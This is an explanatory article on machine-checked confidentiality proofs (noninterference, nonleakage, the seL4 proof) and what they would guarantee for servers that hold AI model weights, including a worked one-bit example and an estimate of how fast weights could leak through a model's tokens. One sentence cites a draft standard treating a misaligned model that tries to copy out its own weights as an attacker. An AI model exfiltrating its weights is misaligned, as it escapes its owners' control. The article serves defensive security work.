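# Machine-checked confidentiality proofs for kernels, hypervisors and enclaves, and what they offer servers that hold AI model weights

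## What is a weight server, and why look to verified kernels for protecting it?

An AI model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that encode what the model can do. For the largest models they fill terabytes. A weight server is a host that loads the weights into the memory of its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do the model's arithmetic) and answers requests with the model's outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running stolen weights costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

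The weights share their machine with a lot of other software, and a fault in much of that software can expose them. The usual remedy is to test and patch it. For a few small systems, researchers have also proved, with a computer checking every step, that one program cannot learn another's secrets through the system. Some of these systems are kernels, the core of an operating system, which controls memory and decides which program runs. Others are hypervisors, which let several operating systems share one machine as separate virtual machines, or monitors, which are small, highly privileged programs that enforce isolation between other software. No known proof of this kind covers a weight server. How much the existing proofs help protect weights depends on whether a server full of GPUs satisfies their assumptions.

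### From encrypted storage to the answer

The weights are stored as encrypted files. When a server starts, it fetches the files and the key. On an ordinary host, the serving program (the application that takes requests and runs the model) reads the files into main memory and decrypts them there. From then on, host memory contains the weights in plaintext, or unencrypted form.

The GPU driver, the software that controls the GPU, then gives the GPU the weights' location in main memory, and the GPU copies them into its own memory. It uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read main memory without going through the CPU. DMA is fast, but it bypasses the checks that the CPU applies to programs. Network cards and disk controllers can also use DMA, so a compromised network card could in principle read the plaintext weights from memory. The defence is an IOMMU, hardware that checks each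 device's memory accesses against a table of permitted addresses and blocks accesses to any other address. Software fills in that table, so the defence works only if the software does so correctly.

Requests arrive through the network card. The serving program turns each request's text into tokens and passes them to the GPU, which combines them with the weights layer by layer and returns a score for each possible next token. The serving program picks a token, repeats the process until the answer is complete, and sends the text back over the network.

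Encryption cannot protect the weights while the GPU is computing with them, because the arithmetic units need the real values. Well-encrypted numbers look random, so multiplying them gives nothing useful. (Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for serving a large model.) *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, therefore treats the computing cores as a target for physical attack and requires tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in plaintext.

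The model's answers depend on the weights, so no workable rule can forbid all flow of information from the weights to the network. The policy has to let one component, the release gate, send out information derived from the weights, and block every other route.

| Software | Its job on the path | What a fault in it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts the machine and runs inside its devices, the GPU included | Load a tampered system or leave memory protection off |
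| Hypervisor | Divides the machine among virtual machines, often controls the IOMMU | Give another virtual machine access to the weights |
| Operating system | Manages memory, files and the network | Let another program read the serving program's memory, or hand it a page that still contains weights |
| GPU driver | Directs copies to and from the GPU | Copy weights to the wrong address |
| Serving program | Decrypts the weights, runs the model, sends answers | Send weights out along with the answers |

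All of this software, plus the hardware under it, makes up the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must work correctly for the secret to stay secret. The difficulty is its size. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts the codebases of leading AI labs at up to billions of lines. The verified part of seL4, the best-known kernel with a security proof, has about 10,000 lines.

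One way to shrink the TCB is to use an enclave, an isolated program that stays protected even from its own machine's operating system. Newer processors extend similar protection to a whole virtual machine. Before releasing the decryption key to an enclave, the owner of the weights wants evidence of what is inside it. The hardware or a monitor provides this through attestation, a signed statement about which software is running. Commercial services already work this way. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX technology, with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt.

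Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it keeps the secret. The host's security also still matters. A white paper from Anthropic on confidential inference lists two approaches for accelerators such as GPUs: building the protection into the accelerator, or connecting the accelerator to an enclave on the CPU. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on the protected environment on the CPU. In such a design, a flaw on the CPU side can undo the protection on the GPU.

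### The attacker

The relevant attacker already runs code on the host or controls a service next to the secret, such as a neighbouring virtual machine, a logging tool or a device driver. It makes little difference whether they got in with a stolen password or through a malicious software package.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and sorts attackers into five classes by resources. The strongest class is a state-backed team. Thiergart and colleagues assume that such a team has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The team will also have a stock of software flaws that nobody has reported. RAND gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library in which people reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years, and expects capable attackers to hold several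 unreported ones at any time. Patching doesn't protect against unreported flaws, but a proof that a kind of leak cannot occur would rule out that leak even through those flaws, as long as they lie in the code that the proof covers.

The draft standard also counts the model itself as a possible attacker, since a misaligned or compromised model might try to copy its own weights out. Version 0.1 has no measures specific to that case.

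A proof about a kernel addresses only part of RAND's list. It can help with flaws in the isolating software and in access control, but not with a bribed engineer, a probe on the circuit board, or a customer who trains an imitation of the model on its answers. RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. Weights are at least suited to such a proof, because they are a set of files and their owner can say which memory they occupy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a later RAND report, contrasts them with the know-how behind AI systems, which generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact because it is spread over source code, documents and people's heads.

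### What published guidance asks for

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. SL1 includes encrypted storage. At SL3, even authorised staff can access the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard. SL4 adds hardware limits on how much data can leave, along with confidential computing, which keeps data inside enclaves while a machine uses it. The enclave may run only audited and signed code, and that code may output only the model's response. These rules are very close to an information-flow policy, which specifies which parts of a system may send information to which others. However, RAND asks for an audit of the code rather than the proof a verification researcher would want.

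Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. RAND first calls for it at SL5, where it wants proofs of correctness for the hardware components critical to the weights' security. It judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. From SL4 upward, RAND advises against trusting software assurances or general-purpose hardware at security-critical junctions, and wants the critical assumptions built into hardware. This counts against verified kernels, which are software assurances, though unusually strong ones. Under this guidance, a verified kernel could be one of the four independent layers of defence that RAND wants at SL4, or one of the eight at SL5, but hardly the only barrier.

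The 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts every system with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", which is an isolated network in a single building rather than a protected program. Only signed code runs there, a physical cap limits outgoing bandwidth, and data stays encrypted until it is inside the accelerator. The draft does not require formal verification. It comes closest when it suggests restricting the accelerators to "fused kernels" that someone has verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. These are GPU kernels, small programs that run on the GPU, rather than operating-system kernels, and a fused one merges several operations. This first draft covers only measures that need years of preparation, so the omission is weak evidence of what its writers think of verified operating systems.

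Other recent documents treat verification as something to develop. Nevo wants DARPA, the US defence research agency, to dedicate a formal verification programme to frontier AI systems, with methods that non-specialists can use. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to rank areas of work by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth and formal verification of security properties ninth. The paper describes the ninth item as provable ways to stop specific AI actions, such as unauthorised exfiltration, which is broader than isolation by a kernel. It discloses that one author co-founded a company that could benefit from that recommendation. NIST, the US standards institute, is still developing security controls for AI systems, with model weights among the components in scope.

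### What a proof adds to testing, and where it stops

Verification starts from a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system may do. People then prove that the code meets it. They often use a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from what came before. A proof is machine-checked if the program accepts every step. Readers of such a proof don't need to trust the people who wrote it, but they still have to trust the checker and understand the theorem, which takes effort. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

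Testing runs the code on selected inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and no test suite can cover a meaningful share of them. A proof covers all of them by treating the inputs as unknowns, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers.

Secrecy is especially hard to test because a leak may not make any single run look wrong. A tester finds it by comparing two runs that differ only in the secret and checking whether an outsider could tell them apart. The proofs centre on noninterference, which means roughly that an outsider could not tell the two runs apart, whatever the two secrets are.

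There is some practical evidence that this works. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in its verified code since it completed that proof in 2009. Over the same years, its developers did find defects outside what the proof covered, as one would expect. These were in unverified configurations, including the multicore one, with small ones in start-up code and in assumptions about the compiler and hardware. Both findings come from the project's own records.

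A proof holds only for the system as modelled. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate this with Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory cells by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. Formal models normally assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Rowhammer violates this assumption, so a machine vulnerable to it is insecure even though the theorem remains true.

Their second example is a two-line program that checks whether an index lies within an array before reading that entry. In a simple model, one could prove that the program affects only the parts of the processor's cache that belong to its own variables. Real processors guess the outcome of the check and read ahead, sometimes beyond the array, which leaves traces in the cache that the Spectre attack exploits. Proofs also often leave out time. Murray and van Oorschot discuss an isolation proof for Arm processors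 whose model includes registers and memory but no clock, so it cannot rule out leaks through timing. They say almost all large information-flow proofs have the same limitation.

What a proof does for a security reviewer, on their account, is move the remaining doubt onto the assumptions. Someone assessing a weight server on a verified kernel could largely set aside the kernel's code and spend the time on whether the model matches the machine, with its GPUs and its devices that use DMA. The main systems that offer such a proof are:

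- seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full privilege), whose confidentiality proof covers its C code.
- CertiKOS, a research kernel from Yale with a secrecy proof that extends from C down to assembly.
- Komodo, a monitor that protects enclaves on Arm processors from a hostile operating system.
- Hyperkernel, Nickel and Serval, three projects from the University of Washington that leave most of the proving to an automatic solver.
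- SeKVM, a version of Linux's KVM hypervisor for multicore machines, and the later proofs about confidential virtual machines.

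## What does a noninterference theorem promise?

Noninterference requires that an outsider see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the secret, whatever the sequence of requests. A server that never transmits its one-bit secret still violates this requirement if it reports an error only when the bit is 1. The model of the machine defines what the outsider can see. Most models have no clock, so their theorems cover storage channels (leaks through a stored value that another program can read) but not timing channels (leaks through how long something takes).

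### The original definition

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Earlier formal work had mostly described security through access rules, such as which user may read or write which file. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objects that such rules describe a mechanism rather than a goal, and that a plainly insecure system can obey them. Goguen and Meseguer instead stated the goal, that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see, and treated a security policy as a list of such statements. Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, proposed a related test for kernels, in which each user of a shared machine must see only behaviour that a private machine could have produced.

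Rushby's 1992 notation is the easiest to work with. A system is a machine in which an action a, such as a command or an instruction, changes the state from s to step(s, a) and returns output(s, a). Each action belongs to a domain, dom(a), a part of the system that the policy treats as one party. The expression u ⇝ v means that the policy lets domain u send information to domain v, and every domain may send information to itself. A sequence of actions α takes the system from state s to state run(s, α), and the initial state is s₀.

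Now let purge(α, v) be the sequence α without the actions of domains that may not inform v. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

The left side is the output a domain receives when it performs action *a* after the full history. The right side is the output it would receive if the forbidden domains had never acted. Rushby describes action *a* as an experiment by which its domain tries to learn something about the history.

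Deleting actions achieves the same thing as comparing two secrets, because in this model secrets enter the machine through actions. Two runs that differ only in their secrets have the same purged version, so if each run looks like the purged one, they also look like each other.

### Policies with a gate

This definition is too strict for a weight server. The server's policy would be Weights ⇝ Gate and Gate ⇝ Network, without Weights ⇝ Network. The purge deletes every action of the Weights domain, so the Network would have to receive the same answers as if nobody had ever loaded a model, and no useful server can meet that requirement. Adding Weights ⇝ Network to the policy doesn't help, because it would allow the weights to bypass the gate.

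Rushby's example is an encryption device. Plaintext messages arrive on one side and leave on the other, and information may pass between the two sides only through the encryption unit or a bypass for message headers. Such a policy is intransitive, meaning that A may inform B and B may inform C, but A may not inform C directly. Goguen and Meseguer meant their definition to cover such policies. According to Rushby, it did not, and Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory treatment in 1986 and 1987.

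Their idea was to look at what happens after an action. If the Gate acts after the Weights domain has acted, it may legitimately have passed something on, so the Weights action should stay in the sequence. If the Gate never acts afterwards, the Weights action should make no difference to the Network, and the purge can delete it. Rushby made this precise with a function called sources, which collects the domains that may inform u, directly or through others, in the course of a sequence. With ⟨⟩ for the empty sequence and a·α for "a, then α", the definition is:

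- sources(⟨⟩, u) = {u}
- sources(a·α, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)}, if dom(a) ⇝ v for some v in sources(α, u)
- sources(a·α, u) = sources(α, u) otherwise

One computes the set by working backwards from the last action, adding an action's domain whenever the policy allows it to inform a domain already in the set. The function ipurge(α, u), for "intransitive purge", deletes each action whose domain is not in the set at that point. Intransitive noninterference is the equation above with ipurge in place of purge. Rushby proved that the two definitions are equivalent for policies without such gates.

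In a 2015 article, van der Meyden argues that this definition still allows information flows it was meant to exclude. The objection matters less in practice because the usual proof method establishes more than the definition requires. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues note in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* that van der Meyden showed Rushby's proof conditions are also sufficient for some of the stronger alternative definitions.

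### Nonleakage

Purging hides the fact that an action took place. Often that fact isn't secret, and the concern is data already in memory. *Information Flow Control Revisited* (von Oheimb, 2004) defined nonleakage for this case. Nonleakage compares the same sequence of actions from two different starting states, without deleting any actions.

Let view(u, s) be the part of state s that domain u can see. Nonleakage requires, for every sequence α, every domain u and all states s and t:

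if view(v, s) = view(v, t) for every v in sources(α, u), then view(u, run(s, α)) = view(u, run(t, α))

So if two starting states differ only in data that may not reach u during the run, u can't tell them apart at the end. Von Oheimb compares outputs at the end, while Murray and colleagues compare views, as here. Von Oheimb also combined the two properties into a stronger one called noninfluence, which hides both secret data and secret actions.

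Von Oheimb used a form of nonleakage to re-examine a smart-card chip, the Infineon SLE66. The earlier security model had counted a secret as revealed only if its representation appeared on the chip's external interface, so it ignored partial leaks. The new proof exposed a leak that the designers already knew about and accepted, in which the chip could reveal one secret value before locking itself completely. However, the model barely specified the chip's individual functions, so he had to take it as an axiom that they did not leak secrets internally.

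Murray and colleagues suggest that nonleakage may suit a system with a fixed schedule available to every domain, since the schedule already reveals which domain ran when. The seL4 proof uses this variant.

### Why checking single steps is enough

There are infinitely many sequences of actions, so nobody can check them one by one. Goguen and Meseguer found a way to reduce the problem to single steps, and Rushby extended it to intransitive policies. The method is called unwinding. Whoever does the proof first decides what each domain can see, which fixes the function view. Three conditions must then hold for every action a, every domain u and all states s and t:

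- Output consistency: if view(dom(a), s) = view(dom(a), t), then output(s, a) = output(t, a). States that look alike to a domain give it the same answers.
- Step consistency: if view(u, s) = view(u, t) and view(dom(a), s) = view(dom(a), t), then view(u, step(s, a)) = view(u, step(t, a)). What u sees after an action depends only on what u and the acting domain could see before it.
- Local respect: if dom(a) may not inform u, then view(u, step(s, a)) = view(u, s). An action changes nothing in the view of a domain that it may not inform.

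These conditions suffice by induction on the length of the sequence. Suppose two copies of the machine start in the same state, and one performs the full sequence while the other performs the purged one. If an action survives the purge, both copies perform it, and step consistency keeps their views the same. If the purge deleted the action, only the first copy performs it, and local respect leaves its view unchanged. The views therefore still match after the last action, and by output consistency the answers match too.

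If the policy has a gate, the two copies must look alike to every domain in sources, not only to u, because the gate's next action may carry part of its own view to u. That set can only shrink as the rest of the sequence gets shorter, so the induction still works. Rushby also confirmed the theorem with a proof checker, which was sensible because many earlier attempts had failed.

A kernel has a fixed list of actions, such as system calls and interrupts, and a proof has to deal with each kind once, for all possible states. The method is also complete for transitive policies. Rushby proved that for every secure system with such a policy, some choice of views satisfies the conditions, so if no choice works, the system leaks.

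In a kernel, dom depends on the state as well as the action, because the kernel has to look up which program is running to identify the caller of a system call. Murray and colleagues handle this by making the scheduler, which chooses the next program, a domain. It may send information to every other domain but receive none from them. The conditions then forbid the scheduler from basing its choice on anyone's secrets. Without this restriction, a program could signal to others by affecting when they run.

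### A weight server with one bit

The smallest useful example has two one-bit registers, both starting at 0. Register w holds the secret, and register n holds what the server has released. The policy is Weights ⇝ Gate ⇝ Network, which omits incoming requests for simplicity.

| Action | Domain | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| load | Weights | Sets w to 1 |
| compute | Weights | Works with w but changes neither register |
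| release | Gate | Copies w into n |
| read | Network | Returns n |

The Weights and Gate domains can see w, and the Network can see n.

Output consistency holds because read is the only action that returns anything, and it returns n, which the Network can see.

Step consistency holds for load because it sets w to 1 whatever its earlier value, and for compute and read because they change nothing. Release sets n to the old value of w. The Gate can see w, so two states that look alike to both the Gate and the Network still look alike to the Network after release.

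Local respect covers the flows that the policy forbids. The Weights domain may not inform the Network, and neither load nor compute changes n. The Gate may not inform the Weights domain, and release does not change w. The Network may not inform any other domain, and read changes nothing.

All three conditions hold, so the server satisfies intransitive noninterference. If the actions run in the order load, release, read, the Network gets a 1. That is allowed because ipurge keeps load when a release follows it. If the order is release, load, read, the Network gets a 0. In this case ipurge deletes load, and the Network would also get a 0 without it.

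The example also shows why step consistency has to mention the acting domain. The original condition, designed for transitive policies, required the Network's new view to depend only on its old view. The states w = 0, n = 0 and w = 1, n = 0 look the same to the Network before release but different after it, so a server that obeys the policy fails the original condition. Rushby used a similar example, with three registers, against Haigh and Young, who had kept the original condition in their own unwinding theorem. He concluded that their theorem was probably either false or applicable to very few systems.

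Now add a shared status register r, which starts at 0 and which the processor sets to 1 when a calculation gives a nonzero result. After compute, r equals w. The kernel should clear r whenever it switches domains, but suppose its programmers forgot. When the Network next runs, read returns r along with n.

After the sequence load, compute, read, the Network reads r = 1. The Gate never acted, so ipurge deletes both Weights actions, and without them r would be 0. The secret has therefore reached the Network without passing through the Gate.

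The local respect condition fails. In the state w = 1, n = 0, r = 0, compute changes r, which the Network can see, although the Weights domain may not inform the Network. If r is left out of the Network's view, output consistency fails instead, because read gives different answers in states that are supposed to look the same to the Network. The fix is to clear r as part of the switch, so that it is always 0 when another domain starts to run.

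Nonleakage also rules out this fault. If one copy starts with w = 0 and another with w = 1, and both perform compute and then read, the values of r differ. But if compute always set r to 1, whatever the weights, r would reveal to the Network only that the Weights domain had run. Nonleakage permits this, although noninterference forbids it. On a weight server that looks harmless, since it mostly reveals that someone is using the model. However, malicious code in the Weights domain could leak w if it could perform compute only when w is 1. Nonleakage would not rule this out, because it compares only runs with the same actions, and these two runs would contain different ones.

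The two properties also differ in what a reviewer has to check. *A note on verifying information flow control systems with Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) points out that plain noninterference depends only on the policy. The views are a tool of the proof, and a bad choice makes the proof fail. In noninfluence, and in nonleakage in the form above, the views are part of the theorem, so a reader has to trust them too. If they wrongly omit something that a domain can see, the theorem can be true and still miss the leak.

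### How a correct implementation can lose secrecy

A kernel's code is long, so verifiers usually prove security for a shorter specification first. They then prove refinement, which means that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. Murray and colleagues estimate that reasoning about seL4's specification takes about a tenth of the effort of reasoning about its code.

For many properties this is enough. If no behaviour in the specification writes outside a buffer, and the code has only behaviours the specification allows, the code never writes outside it either. Secrecy doesn't carry over in this way. As Ryan explains in the tutorial *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, outlawing certain behaviours cannot capture secrecy, because it depends on how behaviours compare with each other. A refinement can remove a behaviour that made two secrets look alike.

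Suppose the specification of the one-bit server lets read return either 0 or 1 before the first release. Both answers are possible whatever the secret is, so the answer seems to reveal nothing. Code that returns the secret, w, in this case is a correct refinement, since w is always 0 or 1, but it reveals the secret. The thesis *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits Jacob with showing in 1989 that a correct refinement can lose secrecy. This is now called the refinement paradox.

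Secrets can also leak through parts of the machine that the specification omits. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) describes "devious" refinements, in which a malicious developer adds a hidden component to the stored data and uses it to keep information and change later results. The forgotten status register is an accidental example of such hidden state.

*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example, a kernel that passes messages between programs through queues. When the recipient's queue is full, one version of the kernel's send function reports an error and another silently drops the message. Both refine the same specification if the proof compares only the contents of the queues. But the version that reports an error lets a recipient signal to a sender by emptying its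 queue or leaving it full, even if the policy lets information flow only from sender to recipient.

Their second leak arises only when several processors run at once. The send function raises a counter before it checks the policy, and lowers it again if the check fails. A failed call therefore leaves nothing changed, and a proof that covers only complete calls does not reveal the leak. But a program on another processor can read the counter before it is lowered and detect the forbidden attempt.

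One solution is a definition of secrecy that refinement cannot break. Von Oheimb's definition for systems with open choices requires that for each possible outcome of one run, some possible outcome of the other looks the same. The specification that allows 0 or 1 meets this requirement, but the code that returns w doesn't. Murray and colleagues instead require every possible outcome of one run to look the same as every possible outcome of the other. Removing outcomes cannot make a statement about all pairs false, so if the specification has this property, the code does too.

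The drawback is that the specification may leave a choice open only if no domain can see the result. "Returns 0 or 1" therefore fails, and the specification's author has to decide what `read` returns. This restriction doesn't help with hardware missing from the model, because a refinement proof can't introduce r if neither the specification nor the formal model of the code contains it.

The alternative is to strengthen refinement itself. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) does this for compilers by requiring that, at the start and end of a run, two states of the compiled program agree on the public variables exactly when the matching states of the source program do. Sun and colleagues apply the idea to individual steps, so that it also covers several processors. A step of the code may change what a domain can see only if the matching step in the specification also does, and the policy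 must treat both steps alike. They report that this adds little work to an ordinary refinement proof. They used it to find two storage channels in the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep programs in separate partitions. An earlier analysis had already reported both channels in the single-core version. Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, instead derives conditions for secure refinement from Morgan's "shadow", the set of secret values that an observer must still consider possible.

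### What the gate may release

In the one-bit server, release copies the entire secret into the Network's register, and the server still satisfies the theorem. All three conditions also hold if w is terabytes of weights and n is a network buffer, whether the Gate sends all the weights, only the model's answers, or nothing. Step consistency allows what the Network sees after a release to depend on anything the Gate could see, and the Gate can see all the weights.

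A proof of this kind would guarantee that no information gets from a server's weights to the network except through the gate. A reviewer could then concentrate on that one component instead of the whole machine. But the theorem doesn't restrict what the gate releases, so it would hold even if the gate output the weights themselves.

The researchers who developed the theory stated these limits. Rushby says in a footnote that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do "is a separate problem". Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues describe the correctness of programs that release data as orthogonal to their proofs. Goguen and Meseguer exclude the case where someone infers unauthorised information from authorised information. For a weight server, that includes a customer who trains an imitation of the model on its answers.

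The gate therefore needs its own specification and proof. According to Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues, the developers of an earlier project, Ironclad, separated the part of each operation that releases data, proved noninterference for what comes before and after it, and proved that the releasing part follows its specification. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues could not use this method for their own kernel because they saw no clear way to separate the release of data from the rest of each system call. It may suit a weight server better, since a designer can put all releases in one place.

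Such a specification could require the gate to pass on only tokens, and only at a limited rate. This would not stop a compromised serving program from encoding the weights in its choice of tokens, but it would limit how fast they could leak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, so a terabyte of weights would take roughly 480 billion tokens. Sending them would take about a year and a half at 10,000 tokens a second and less than a week at a million tokens a second, though the noninterference theorem is the same in both cases.

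## What has been proved about the seL4 microkernel?

seL4 has a machine-checked proof that no domain can learn another's secrets through the data the kernel stores, unless the policy allows it. The proof applies to the kernel's C code and covers single-core configurations on 32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors. No equivalent exists for x86-64, for one kernel running on several cores, or for a kernel that controls an IOMMU. An ordinary GPU server has many cores and depends on DMA, so it falls outside the proof.

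### Capabilities

seL4 provides threads, separate address spaces, message passing, interrupt handling and access control, and very little else. File systems, network software and almost all device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, calls it "the assembly language of OSes", because developers have to build everything an application normally expects on top of it.

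A program can use a resource only if it holds a capability for it. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a page of memory or a thread, with a set of rights, such as reading or writing. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, and programs refer to them by position. A program therefore cannot forge a capability, and if it guesses a position that holds none, the kernel rejects the request.

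At start-up, the kernel gives one initial program full authority over the machine. This program creates the domains, gives each one its capabilities, and then destroys itself. The confidentiality proof applies from then on. A domain can be as large as a whole Linux system with its applications. Programs inside a domain can still allocate memory, exchange messages and pass each other capabilities. Programs in different domains can communicate only through the shared memory and one-way notifications that the initial program set up.

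### From access rights to permitted flows

In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented the confidentiality proof in *seL4*. They assume that, after start-up, all software outside the kernel is malicious and works together to break the policy. The attacker knows the kernel's code and the whole configuration, but not the contents of the other domains.

The proof starts from an access-control policy, a graph whose nodes are domains and whose arrows are rights, such as the right to read another domain's memory or send it a notification. Every memory location and kernel object belongs to one domain. The policy must include every right that the capabilities in the system confer. It must also not let any domain pass capabilities to another, since the recipient could then gain rights that are not in the policy.

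Sewell and colleagues had already proved two results about such policies in 2011. Authority confinement means no domain's rights grow beyond the policy. Integrity means a running domain, and the kernel when acting on its behalf, changes only what the policy allows that domain to change.

Neither result covers what a domain can learn. Murray and colleagues therefore compute an information-flow policy from the access-control policy, in two steps:

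1. For each domain, they find its extent, which is the set of domains it can learn about directly. A domain is in its own extent. Another domain is in it if the first can read its memory, or if the kernel reads its data during a system call and reveals something about them in the result.
2. They set A ⇝ B if the access-control policy lets A change anything that belongs to a domain in B's extent.

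Nobody has verified a weight server this way, but the rules are easy to try on the one with the policy Weights ⇝ Gate ⇝ Network. Suppose the Gate can read a page that belongs to the Weights domain, the Network can read a page that belongs to the Gate, and each domain can change only its own memory. The extents are:

- Weights: {Weights}
- Gate: {Gate, Weights}
- Network: {Network, Gate}

The rules produce the policy the server needs. The Weights domain can change itself and is in the Gate's extent, so Weights ⇝ Gate. Likewise, Gate ⇝ Network. The rules don't produce Weights ⇝ Network, because the Weights domain can't change anything in the Network's extent.

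If the Weights domain writes its results into a page that belongs to the Gate, it can change the Gate, which is in the Network's extent, so the rules produce Weights ⇝ Network. The theorem would then no longer guarantee that information from the weights has to go through the Gate. The rules treat each domain as a single unit, so they don't distinguish the page the Weights domain writes to from the page the Network reads. Even a notification from Weights to Gate would have this effect, so the Gate would have to check for new results itself. What the theorem guarantees therefore depends on small design choices like this one, even when the kernel is the same.

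### The fixed schedule

seL4's original scheduler chose threads by priority across the whole system, so one program could affect when another ran. For the proof, the developers added a scheduler that gives each domain time slices of fixed length in a fixed order. Within a slice, the highest-priority thread that is ready in that domain runs. If none is ready, the processor idles until the slice ends. The choice of domain therefore depends only on the schedule.

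The scheduler is a special domain: information may flow from it to all other domains, but not from them to it. According to the seL4 project's summary of its proofs, confidentiality holds between the scheduler's domains, not between arbitrary threads. The theorem therefore doesn't protect two programs in the same domain from each other.

Until 2026, developers had to compile the schedule into the kernel. Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic (2025), in *Runtime Domain Schedules*, proposed letting a program with a special capability load schedules at run time and switch between them. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has since implemented and verified the change. A system can now use long slices while its virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards. Klein and colleagues expected the existing information-flow proof to carry over to systems where the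 capability no longer exists or no program uses it. A program that kept switching schedules in response to demand would need a separate argument, because its choices could carry information.

### The theorem and its four premises

The theorem is about an abstract specification of the kernel, a state machine written in 4,970 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. One step of this machine covers everything a domain does between two timer ticks.

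The steps are this large to avoid a false sign of a leak. Some long system calls pause at intervals to check for interrupts, and the number of checks depends on the caller's data. In the model, the answers to these checks come from an infinite list, and each check moves one place along it, so the position in the list works as a rough clock. With smaller steps, a change in that position would look like a leak of the caller's data, even though no other domain can read the clock before the next tick. By then, the position depends only on when the tick came.

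The property is a form of nonleakage. Let view(p, s) be the contents, in state s, of all domains in p's extent, and let sources(n, s, p) be the domains that may inform p, directly or through others, during the next n steps. For the scheduler, written Sched, the view includes which domain is running and how much of its slice is left. Nonleakage requires, for every number of steps n, every domain p and all reachable states s and t:

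if view(Sched, s) = view(Sched, t), and view(v, s) = view(v, t) for every v in sources(n, s, p), then view(p, s′) = view(p, t′)

Here s′ and t′ are any states that the kernel can reach from s and t in n steps.

Unlike von Oheimb's nonleakage, this version also rules out leaks by malicious code that acts only when a secret bit is 1. This version fixes only the number of steps, and it treats a program's code and registers as part of its domain's contents. Two runs with different weights may therefore contain completely different actions, but the difference must still not be detectable from the Network unless the policy allows it. Code in one domain can still find out how many steps the others took, but the schedule already reveals that.

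The theorem has the form

invs(s₀) ∧ pas-refined-wellformed(pas, s₀) ∧ only-timer-irq(s₀) ∧ sscc(pas, s₀) → nonleakage

where s₀ is the state at the end of start-up and pas is the access-control policy. The four premises are:

- invs: the kernel's internal data are consistent, for example in the ways that the earlier correctness proof needs.
- pas-refined-wellformed: the policy covers all the rights that exist in s₀ and obeys the restrictions on passing capabilities.
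- only-timer-irq: every interrupt except the timer's is off.
- sscc ("safe subject-crossing capabilities"): for every capability that reaches into another domain, there is a spare copy that no domain can delete.

All four concern only the starting state, and the proofs show that the kernel preserves what they require. So a reviewer has to check the configuration only once, at the end of start-up, rather than monitor it while the system runs.

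### The proof by cases

Murray and colleagues reduce the theorem to a condition on single steps, which they had shown to be equivalent to nonleakage. When domain c is running, p's view after a step must depend only on p's view before it, the scheduler's view and, if c may inform p (c ⇝ p), c's view. The proof has two cases, depending on whether c may inform p.

If c may not inform p and p is an ordinary domain, the 2011 integrity theorem implies that c changes nothing in p's extent. This is the local respect condition, so proving it took the team little extra work. If p is the scheduler, the only part of its view that can change is the position in the list of interrupts, which always moves to the next tick.

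The case where c may inform p took most of the effort. In that case p's view may change, and the proof must show that nothing outside the permitted views affects the change. For most system calls, this meant proving that the kernel reads only data the caller may see, and much of that proof was automatic.

Some of the project's hardest proofs were for calls that cross domains. When a program sends a notification to another domain, the kernel has to check the state of the receiving end, for instance whether a thread is waiting there, but the sender must not learn that state. The team went through every possible state and proved that the sender sees the same result each time.

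This case also includes switches between domains. On Arm, seL4 keeps one page of memory that all threads share and rewrites it for whichever thread is running. The proof had to establish that nothing from the old domain remains in this page or in the processor's registers when the new domain starts. Any leftover data would be the same kind of fault as the forgotten status register in the one-bit server.

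### From the specification to the C code

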